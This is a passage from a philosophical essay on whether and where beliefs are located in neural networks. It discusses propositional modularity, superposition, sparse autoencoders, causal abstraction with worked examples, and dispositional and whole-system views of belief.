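Separate beliefs might be found in the activations of the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" always produces the same pattern in Network A, and other propositions produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing its input, whereas people go on believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights produce all the patterns, so Ramsey and colleagues could not make sense of the idea that one disposition was active while another was idle.

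Paul Smolensky replied that beliefs can be separate without being in separate places. A simplified network might judge a proposition true when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If proposition p has the inputs (2, 1) and proposition q has (1, 2), weights of (1, 1) give both a score of 3, so the network accepts both. Changing the weights to (3, −2) gives p a score of 6 − 2 = 4 and q a score of 3 − 4 = −1, so the network now accepts only p, although both scores depend on both weights. On Smolensky's account, a network believes p if its weights fall anywhere in the region of possible weights that gives p a positive score. Such beliefs have content and can be lost one at a time. But that region isn't a part of the network, and Smolensky accepted that beliefs defined this way were not separate causes in the network's processing.

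Andy Clark looked for separate causes in the network's activations. Statistical analysis can sort a trained network's activation patterns into clusters that have a recognisable meaning and different effects on the output. Stich and Warfield objected that only some networks have such clusters. The clusters may also represent categories that cannot be the content of a belief. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, the clusters separated vowels from consonants.

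Clark later proposed a test that doesn't require separate states: a belief caused an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it. Stich answered with a new version of the Clouseau case. Suppose Clouseau used only his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief did nothing. This is a problem of overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each would have been enough. An interventionist could try to repair the test by keeping the hotel belief idle while removing the train belief, but that requires a way to manipulate one belief without the other, which Network A doesn't seem to allow.

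Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the second premise directly. As they understood it, the argument assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. An even simpler memory, with only two weights, shows how the assumption can fail. Store one item with strength a along the direction (1, 1) and another with strength b along (1, −1), so that the weights are

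w = a(1, 1) + b(1, −1) = (a + b, a − b)

Two items, a and b, can be stored together in the weights (a + b, a − b). If a is 3 and b is 2, the weights are (5, 1). The cue (1, 1) retrieves 5 + 1 = 6, and the cue (1, −1) retrieves 5 − 1 = 4. Erasing the second item by setting b to 0 changes the weights to (3, 3). The first cue still retrieves 6, but the second now retrieves 0. The second item can therefore be erased without changing what the first cue retrieves, even though each weight helps to store both items.

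Ramsey objected that no feature of Forster and Saidel's network was truly both discrete and distributed. One could object similarly here, because a and b are discrete but neither is a weight. The dispute is then about whether a direction can count as a part of a network. Woodward's account gives no obvious reason to exclude directions, since a researcher can set b to any value without changing a.

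Egan gives a different reason to doubt the second premise, arguing that a cause may be distinct in one science without being distinct in the science below it. Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause even though the chemical structure that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The example is poor, because biochemists had known for decades which change in haemoglobin produces the disease. The general point is still good, but it doesn't help a researcher find a particular belief in Network A.

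Daniel Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argued that any problem here comes from superpositional storage, in which the same neurons store many things at once, and not from distribution. A belief spread over a thousand neurons that stored nothing else would be distributed, but a researcher could still switch it off separately.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

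Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden code with a discrete item for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Interpretability researchers have since found hidden codes in networks, although most of the items in them don't represent propositions.

These codes rely on superposition, in which properties outnumber neurons. The earlier example had two neurons and only two properties, Seattle and French. A network can add a third property, rain, by placing the three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Seattle, (−0.5, 0.87) for French and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. It reads a property by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in that property's direction, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

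| Text | Neurons | Seattle | French | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seattle | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Seattle and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one property is present, the network reads it perfectly. When two are present, it reads both at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best when few properties are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) found that small networks learned to use it under that condition.

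A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes a vector of activations x from the model, computes a much longer list of numbers f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets E, D, b and c so as to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises mistakes in rebuilding x. The second penalises large values in f, which pushes most of them to zero, provided the columns of D have a fixed length. Each column is a direction in the model's activations, which researchers call a feature. In the two-neuron example, a sparse autoencoder with three features should find the directions for Seattle, French and rain, because a text with one property then needs only one feature. Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to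 split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for Hebrew script and one for DNA sequences.

Some learned features do behave like separate causes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a model's MLP blocks instead of rebuilding its activations. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active along the way. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas and was active alongside the longer route. Ramsey and colleagues thought nobody could give this kind of answer about a distributed network.

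Other features are less reliable. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on the word "short", because a feature for that particular word represented its first letter instead. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to steer two models towards chosen concepts and found that sparse autoencoder features worked much less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed part of the problem to the choice of features. Features that respond to a concept in the input often do not push the output towards it, and selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so its name can be a poor guide to what it causes. The features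 may also differ from one training run of the autoencoder to the next.

### Locating a concept and locating a belief

Even a perfectly separate feature for Paris would not be a belief about Paris. Network A had similar features for dogs, its seventh and eighth input units, but they did not separate the belief that dogs have fur from the belief that dogs have paws.

Features for the individual words in a sentence are not enough to represent a belief. If the features for Paris, Rome and "north of" are all active, the model might be processing the claim that Paris is north of Rome or that Rome is north of Paris. The network must also represent which city has which role and mark the claim as accepted, perhaps with a truth direction.

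In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had found something that controlled whether the model talked about the bridge, but not its belief that the bridge is in San Francisco. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) has called for work on finding such beliefs, which he calls propositional interpretability. Its aim, according to *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, is to describe a network's workings in terms of attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing or desiring that something is so.

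Features also last no longer than the activation patterns that Ramsey and colleagues rejected as candidates for belief. The Dallas experiment changed which state the model was processing, but it did not change whatever the model believed about Texas. It also relied on the model's existing belief that Sacramento is the capital of California. Lasting beliefs like this are presumably stored in the weights that connect features for California and for capitals to a feature for Sacramento. If so, a belief is more like a link between features than a feature. To restore propositional modularity, researchers would then have to show that they can change one such link without changing the others.

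## The view that location depends on a higher-level causal model

If a belief is more like a link between features than a feature, a list of a network's features won't show where its beliefs are. Researchers can instead start from the role a content plays. In the Dallas experiment, the role of "the state is Texas" was to lead from a city to a capital. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes that researchers first write down a simple causal model with a variable for that role, then look for whatever structure in the network plays it. On this account, that structure is the content's vehicle. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) named this strategy "what-then-where".

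### Causal models and abstraction

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. A simple algorithm can also be a causal model.

Geiger and colleagues take their main example from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two circles and two stars get a "yes", and so do a circle with a star and a square with a cross, because both pairs are different. Two circles followed by a square with a cross get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not managed it. If each object is either 0 or 1, an obvious algorithm has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three further variables:

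B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Here C is the answer, with 1 for "yes", and B₁ = 1 represents the first pair as being the same.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, such as B₂ = 1, and leaves every other mechanism as it was.

The simple model is a constructive abstraction of a network if it results from leaving out some of the network's details in a causally consistent way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that this always comes down to three steps: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging groups of the others into single variables, and merging some of the values that these new variables can take. The groups must not overlap. The result then has to satisfy this condition for every intervention i that targets whole groups:

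simplify(result of i in the network) = result of simplify(i) in the simple model

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the terms of the simple model. Or the researcher can translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. Both procedures must give the same result. This is a much stricter requirement than matching answers, because the simple model must also correctly predict what would happen if someone changed the intermediate steps.

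### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues built a small network that meets the condition. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second layer compares the pairs with each other:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

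g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything higher counts as "no". The minus signs are essential because with +0.99 in both places, two different pairs would give 1.98, which is wrongly a "no".

To match the network to the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, assign h₃ and h₄ to B₂, and ignore the second hidden layer. If h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₁ is 1. The table uses the input (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first two values are equal and the last two differ. It shows what happens when a researcher patches in activations from runs with a different first pair.

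| Patch | First hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | No |
| h₁ and h₂, from a run with (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | Yes |
| h₁ only, from a run with (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | No |
| h₂ only, from a run with (1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.01 | No |

Patching both units in effect sets B₁ to 0 in the algorithm. Both pairs now count as different, so the answer should change to "yes", and it does. Patching one unit is not reliable, because each unit detects only one of the two ways the pair can differ. With (0, 1) as the other pair, patching h₂ alone would have changed the answer, and with (1, 0), patching h₁ alone would have. So only the two units together are the vehicle for "the first pair is the same".

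The example also shows why this test is stricter than probing. The unit g₃ is 0 whenever the first pair is the same and 1 whenever it is different, so a probe could read the relation from it perfectly. But suppose the input is (1, 1, 0, 0) and a researcher changes g₃ from 0 to 1. Setting B₁ to 0 in the algorithm would make it answer "no", because one pair would then count as different and the other as the same. The network's output stays at 0, which means "yes", so g₃ does not have B₁'s causal role even though it carries the right information.

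The match holds only for activations that some input can produce. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both equal to 1. If a researcher set both to 1, their equality should mean "same", but the network would compute its output as if the pair were different. *Causal Abstraction* therefore leaves the simple model's variable undefined for such values. This restriction is sensible, but it means that a location established this way doesn't guarantee how the network will behave in states that no input produces.

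### Why trained networks need a rotation

There is little reason to expect training to produce such a tidy network. If a network uses distributed representations, there may be no separate groups of neurons to assign to B₁ and B₂.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units mix the inputs:

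h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Patching shows that h₁ does not stand for p. On the input (0, 1), the hidden units are at (−0.34, 0.94). Replacing h₁ with its value from a run on (1, 1) changes them to (0.60, 0.94). If h₁ stood for p, the network would now answer "true", but it still answers "false" because the sum is only 1.54.

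The mixing is just a rotation by 20 degrees, and a researcher can undo it by using two new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Now y₁ always equals p and y₂ always equals q. Setting y₁ to 1 on the input (0, 1) and rotating back gives hidden unit values of (0.60, 1.28). They add up to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true". The vehicle for p is a direction across both neurons.

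Geiger, Harding and Icard call a change of coordinates like this a translation. It must be one-to-one, so it loses no information about the network. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network in the new coordinates. They propose that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, once researchers have settled which translations to allow. That choice matters because, with no limits on translations, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that gives the right answers.

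In a larger network nobody can guess the rotation. Distributed alignment search finds one by trial and correction, without changing the network:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and rotate the activations of a chosen layer in both runs.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to one variable, such as B₁, from the source run into the base run. Rotate back and let the network finish.
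3. Make the matching change in the algorithm and compare the two answers.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the answers agree more often, and repeat with new inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of cases in which they agree. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers trained a network on the same-different task, with random vectors as the objects. With the best rotation of the first hidden layer, the network's answers agreed with the algorithm's every time. The best assignment of whole groups of neurons found in their search reached 0.60, where chance is roughly 0.5. They also tried a rival algorithm that remembers the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. It also solves the task perfectly, but its interchange intervention accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer. The method can therefore distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers,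 which is impossible from observing the network's outputs alone.

The method can also find apparent matches to the causal model in networks that haven't learned the task. The researchers tested it on untrained networks that performed no better than chance. It found nothing in small ones, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a big enough random network contains structure that a search can exploit. The reported accuracies were also measured on the same data used to learn the rotations, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

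A second experiment shows that researchers can find a vehicle without knowing its content. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". In the ninth layer, they found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. But they could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The two words determine whether one entails the other, so copying both between runs also copies the relation. The subspace apparently represented the two words, and the network may have computed the relation only later. In the same-different network, by contrast, the subspace for "the first pair is the same" did not split into the identities of the objects.

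Later work extended the method to language models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the Alpaca model, using a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. In tests on Llama2-7B, *RAVEL* (2024) found that features spread across activations separated an entity's properties better than single neurons did.

These vehicles are all activations, and lasting beliefs are harder to fit into this view. In a simple model that goes from city to state to capital, "the state is Texas" is the value of a variable, but "Austin is the capital of Texas" is part of the mechanism that turns states into capitals. The definition of a causal model also allows researchers to treat weights as variables, with a high-level variable for the city stored as the capital of Texas. Editing weights would then be a kind of intervention on the simple model, and researchers could check its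 effects against the model's predictions.

### When the vehicle is an operation

Rotations are a mild kind of translation. Geiger and colleagues also describe a circuit that needs a stranger one. It solves the same-different task with two intermediate variables:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike, otherwise 0

C = D₂

The circuit computes D₂ directly from all four inputs, and D₁ affects nothing. Even so, the original algorithm is an abstraction of this circuit under translation. The translation sets B₁ equal to D₁ and sets B₂ to 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree. This value of B₂ is correct because D₁ and D₂ agree exactly when the second pair is the same. For example, if the first pair is different (D₁ = 0) and the pairs are not alike (D₂ = 0), the second pair must be the same.

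Suppose a researcher wants the circuit to treat the first pair as different. Setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the answer, because no other variable depends on D₁. Setting D₂ to a fixed value would make the answer the same for every second pair. The researcher has to set D₁ to 0 and give D₂ a new mechanism, so that it is 1 when the second pair is different. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the answer then correctly changes from "no" to "yes". To make the circuit treat the first pair as the same, the researcher sets D₁ to 1 and makes D₂ equal to 1 when the second pair is the same.

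Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicle representing the first pair as the same in this circuit can't be a set of activation values, because the values of D₁ carry the information but have no effect, while the values of D₂ have an effect but don't indicate whether the first pair is the same. They argue that we have to think of the vehicle as the operation that puts the circuit into the state of representing "same". If the first pair really is the same, performing that operation doesn't change what the circuit does, so in a sense the circuit was already in that state.

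A strict interventionist would find nothing wrong with this, because the operations give a researcher complete control over B₁ and B₂, including the ability to change either one without disturbing the other. But "location" seems the wrong word. Removing D₁ from the circuit would not change any answers, and no other part is specific to the first pair. The operation also makes D₂ compute something new, so the researcher is supplying part of the process that the circuit was supposed to contain.

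A defender could reply that rotations do the same thing, since setting y₁ in the "p and q" network also replaces the mechanisms of two neurons at once. That is formally right, so the difference must come from how the networks work. The output unit of the "p and q" network adds up its inputs, and the sum h₁ + h₂ equals 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂, so the network uses y₁ directly. In the harder circuit, the translation depends on checking whether D₁ and D₂ agree, which no weighted sum can do and no part of the circuit does.

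This is a reason to allow directions and subspaces as locations, but not to allow only those. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences, and the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The second symbol has no direction of its own in such a network, but the network's activations still determine which symbol came second, and the network uses them to reproduce it. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium* (2026), Fintan Mallory argues that the vehicles in language models are not all of one kind, whether neurons, activation patterns or regions of activation space. One can accept that and still require a vehicle to be something the network uses.

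Geiger and colleagues accept that the harder circuit implements the algorithm, but deny that every implementation explains much. An explanation is more useful if it helps to predict what a system will do with new inputs. If a child uses a general variable for sameness to compare shapes and faces, the child should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down, as long as information about the arrows reaches that variable. A translation that doesn't reflect how the system works gives little reason to expect this. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear translations and found that locating variables helped to predict how models would perform on variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. This is a good practical argument for preferring some translations, but it makes "the network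 represents this here" partly a claim about what researchers can predict.

### How a network can misrepresent

Part of a network might play the role of a variable without representing anything. According to Sprevak and Fallon, John Krakauer and William Ramsey (one of the three philosophers behind the argument about Network A) object to similar claims in neuroscience, arguing that "causal mediator" explanations work equally well. On that view, h₁ and h₂ pass the first pair's effect on to the rest of the network, and calling them a representation adds nothing to the explanation.

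Geiger and colleagues, unlike Yetman, require that a representation be capable of being wrong. They also assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, so their account explains only what the intermediate states represent. In the simple algorithm, someone can create an error by setting B₂ to 0 when both members of the second pair are smiling faces. B₂ is then wrong, and so is the answer. In a network, the error should be able to arise without such an intervention.

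For example, suppose that the hand-built network's second input no longer affects h₂, because the weight between them is 0 instead of 1. Then h₂ is always 0, and a first pair of (0, 1) leaves h₁ and h₂ at (0, 0), just as a matching pair would. The network then continues as if the pair matched and gets the final answer wrong. This happens for 4 of the 16 possible inputs. It is natural to say that the network fails because it has misrepresented the pair.

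However, the algorithm is now only an approximate abstraction of the network, and a different algorithm fits the network perfectly. In that algorithm, B₁ is 1 unless the first pair is (1, 0). If (0, 0) just means "the first pair is not (1, 0)", then it is true of (0, 1), and the network has made no mistake. One can treat any error this way, by building it into the model and calling it correct. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation depends on sometimes preferring a less accurate model to a more accurate one.

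They suggest two reasons for such a preference. The first is that the less accurate model may be simpler, and simple models may predict more. This is plausible when the exceptions are few and scattered, but it gives little reason to prefer the original algorithm in the damaged network, where the rival is about as simple. The second, for which they cite Cameron Buckner, is that a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. If the damaged network were still being trained on the same-different task, correcting its errors would tend to push it back towards the original algorithm, which would be a reason to read (0, 0) as "same". A network whose training has finished gets no such correction, so any claim that it misrepresents would have to rest on what it was trained to do.

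## The view that beliefs and goals belong to the whole system

In the harder same-different circuit, no part stood for "the first pair is the same", yet the circuit as a whole behaved as if it represented this. Perhaps beliefs are generally like that. If so, asking where a model's belief about the Space Needle is would be like asking where a car's top speed is. A car's top speed depends on its engine, gears and shape, but it is a property of the whole car, so looking for it in any one part would be a mistake.

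Three logically independent arguments lead to this view. Daniel Dennett argues from what makes it true that a system believes something, Eric Schwitzgebel from what a belief is, and Max Bennett and Peter Hacker from what it makes sense to say.

### The chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) recalls hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

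This could happen if a program scored positions partly by how many squares its pieces attack. The queen attacks more squares than any other piece, so bringing it out tends to raise the score. The program would then have the habit even though no line of its code describes it. One could also describe the program as wanting to get its queen out early, which would make the example about a goal.

Dennett calls the designer's way of predicting the program the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as having beliefs and goals, and expects it to do what would be rational given them. One could instead take the design stance and assume that the system will work as designed, or take the physical stance and calculate what its matter will do. The physical stance is the most reliable but usually takes far too much calculation. For example, we can easily predict that a person will duck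 when a brick comes at them, but not by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

Dennett argues against Fodor by pointing to beliefs that hardly anyone has ever thought about, such as the belief that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. If people have this belief only because they would produce the right inner sentence when asked, then dispositions explain at least some beliefs.

The chess example shows that an attribution can be true and useful even when no part of the system matches it, but not that this is always so. Dennett allows that brains may contain something like written sentences, and even that thinking may require them, but he regards this as an empirical question that the success of belief talk does not settle.

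### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern can be objective without being a part of anything, so beliefs need not be convenient fictions even if they have no matching parts. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones except where there are random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule and a list of exceptions can take fewer. Ten bits are enough to identify any dot, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the list saves nothing and there is no longer a pattern.

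Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. The stripes are therefore objective, although no single dot is striped.

The Game of Life provides an example closer to belief. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and one simple rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. An enormous arrangement of cells could, in principle, work as a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its behaviour by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or more quickly by working out White's best move. The quicker method would sometimes fail, for instance if the program played badly, but its success wouldn't depend on finding a hidden part, since every cell is visible.

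Dennett also holds that beliefs understood this way have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its message will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. This fits Woodward's account of causation well, because an experimenter can change what passers-by believe and observe the effect without knowing where their beliefs are.

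By this standard, whether a language model has beliefs depends on how well attributing them predicts what it does. In the 2026 experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a single belief state predicted the choices of highly capable models well, so the experiments are direct evidence that these models have beliefs.

Two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same person, disagree about what she will do next, and have equally good records in the long run, each dismissing the other's successes as noise. Dennett accepts that, by his standard, there may then be no further fact about which beliefs she really has. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is clearly present, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. This test would exclude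 contrived interpretations, but it also makes the system's physical states matter again, not just its behaviour.

### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Dennett's argument is about when an attribution is true, while Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, explains what the attributed state consists in. To believe something is to have dispositions that match the stereotype of that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". Someone who believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle will normally say so when asked, go to Seattle to see it, feel surprised by a postcard that places it in Portland, and infer that it is in Washington State. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so a person keeping a secret can have the belief without saying so.

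Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts enjoy parties, talk a lot and like meeting people. Their brains give them these tendencies, but being extraverted is just having them, and nobody expects to find extraversion itself in a particular lobe.

Schwitzgebel imagines a woman called Andi to show that a stored sentence isn't enough for belief. A future brain scanner finds a sentence in her head that means "giraffes are born six feet tall", stored wherever beliefs are supposed to be. But Andi says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she is surprised when a zookeeper tells her otherwise. It would be odd to say she had believed they were six feet tall all along. However, Fodor also required a belief to play the right causal role, and Andi's sentence has no effects. The example therefore refutes only the cruder view that storing a sentence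 is enough for believing it.

Schwitzgebel's practical argument is better. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel imagines two friends with the same dispositions but very different inner workings, and supposes that we say that one "believes" things and the other "schmelieves" them. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, since that is what tells us how each of them will act and feel. The new word would do the job that "believe" does now. (The argument assumes that different mechanisms can support one belief, which is a question in its own right.)

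This account also handles partial belief well, which Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, identifies as Schwitzgebel's main argument for it. ROME's edits work in only one direction, which raised the puzzle of whether GPT stores one belief twice. The account removes this puzzle because a dispositionalist doesn't need to count beliefs. After such an edit, the model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the new statement and lacks others, and there may be nothing more to say about what it believes.

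In Schwitzgebel's version, the relevant dispositions include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a model without consciousness would at best be a borderline believer. He expects the question of AI consciousness to remain unsettled for a long time, and suggests the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the other dispositions. A language model could then believe* that Paris is the capital of France whether or not it is conscious.

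### The part-whole fallacy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused many of their colleagues of a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). The fallacy is to ascribe to a brain what only a whole person or animal can do, such as believing, deciding or remembering. Following Wittgenstein, they argued that such statements are senseless rather than false. We learn to ascribe beliefs to people from what they say and do, and a hippocampus doesn't say or do anything of that kind.

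This is a stronger claim than Dennett's or Schwitzgebel's, because no experiment could count against it. It also applies to fewer statements. "Layer 17 believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle" would commit the fallacy, but interpretability researchers rarely mean that. They usually mean that the model believes it, or behaves as if it did, and that layer 17 contains something responsible for this. An example from Dennett helps to show the difference. Someone who thought that a bank statement described banknotes moving between boxes in a vault might explain an overdraft as a box of anti-dollars. The customer is overdrawn, and the overdraft is not in any box. But the bank's record of the overdraft is in a particular computer, and changing that record would affect the customer.

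Dennett also thinks that parts of a system can have contents, as long as nobody confuses these with the beliefs of the whole system. A signal from a frog's eye may carry one content for the next stage of processing and another for the frog. It seems right to treat most features in a language model this way. A feature for words beginning with S can carry content for later layers without being one of the model's beliefs.

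Bennett and Hacker's argument is hard to apply to language models for another reason. They thought it made sense to ascribe beliefs only to living human beings and things that behave like them. Anyone who uses the argument to show that a belief belongs to the whole model must first show that the whole model is the kind of thing that can have beliefs.

### What behaviour leaves open

The main objection to the arguments from prediction and dispositions is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman imagines a driver called Maha who is asked to collect her children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she arrives. She may have used a map, tried every possible route until one worked, or always turned right, which in this town happens to lead to the school. Failing to arrive would be just as hard to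 interpret, since roadworks can stop a driver who has a perfect map. Yetman concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish that a system is using a representation.

A dispositionalist can reply that one journey is only a small part of Maha's profile. If a road is closed or the journey starts somewhere else, a driver who always turns right may get lost while one with a good map finds another way. McCoy and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, and found that it often judged that one sentence followed from another simply because they used the same words. By that rule, "The doctor saw the lawyer" would follow from "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT did well on common tests, where the rule usually works, but failed on sentences chosen to break it. Maha's case shows that we shouldn't infer much from a few successes, but belief could still be a matter of dispositions.

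Ned Block's look-up table example (1981) is harder to answer, because the machine has all the same dispositions to behave as a believer. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of every conversation up to a certain length. It passes any test of conversation within that limit just by finding the right entry. Nobody could build it, because even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences of twenty words. But if the machine is possible in principle and has no beliefs, then behaving like a believer is not enough to be one.

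Dennett seems committed to saying that the machine has beliefs. In *Brainstorms*, two robots run programs that work differently but produce equivalent behaviour, and Dennett holds that whatever one believes, the other believes too. Schwitzgebel could say that the machine has no experiences and so has at best borderline beliefs, but it would still have plenty of beliefs*. Both answers are hard to accept. A more plausible view would add that a believer must produce its behaviour in the right sort of way, for example by combining information instead of retrieving finished replies.

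That change would place a requirement on how the whole system is organised. A system could meet it even if no part was specific to the Space Needle, so the change wouldn't give each belief a location. In Block's machine, by contrast, every reply has an exact address, but that makes it no easier to say where any belief is.

Real language models are not mere look-up tables, though they do memorise some text. As evidence, Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a GPT model sixty numerical colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then changed all the pairings systematically, so that the individual pairs were unfamiliar but the relations between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36%. It scored 13% when they shuffled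 the pairings at random. Memorised pairs would not explain why it did so much better when only the relations were preserved.

### A disposition and its basis

A glass is fragile because of the bonds between its molecules, which philosophers call the basis of its disposition to break. The bonds have locations, and a manufacturer can make the glass less fragile by strengthening them, but fragility is a fact about how the whole glass would respond to a knock. Similarly, a mechanic can lower a car's top speed by adjusting an electronic limiter in one small box, but the top speed is not located in that box.

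Schwitzgebel accepts something like this for belief. The blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) allows that people might get the dispositions that make up a belief by having representations. The representations would then help explain the belief but would not be the belief itself.

An intervention on the basis can therefore show which part of a network supports a disposition and how much of the profile depends on that part. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that after researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But this edit didn't work in reverse either, so for a dispositionalist it moved the model only part of the way towards a new belief. Even an edit that changed the whole profile would only show that the belief depends on the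 edited part. Of the four meanings of "located", the whole-system view rules out "constituted by" and leaves "stored at", "carried at" and "changeable at" open.

The distinction between a belief and its basis in the network matters when one set of weights supports thousands of beliefs, or when stored content has lost its influence, as in Andi's case. A representationalist might object that the distinction is only verbal. If every belief had its own separate basis, it would hardly matter whether researchers called that basis the belief.

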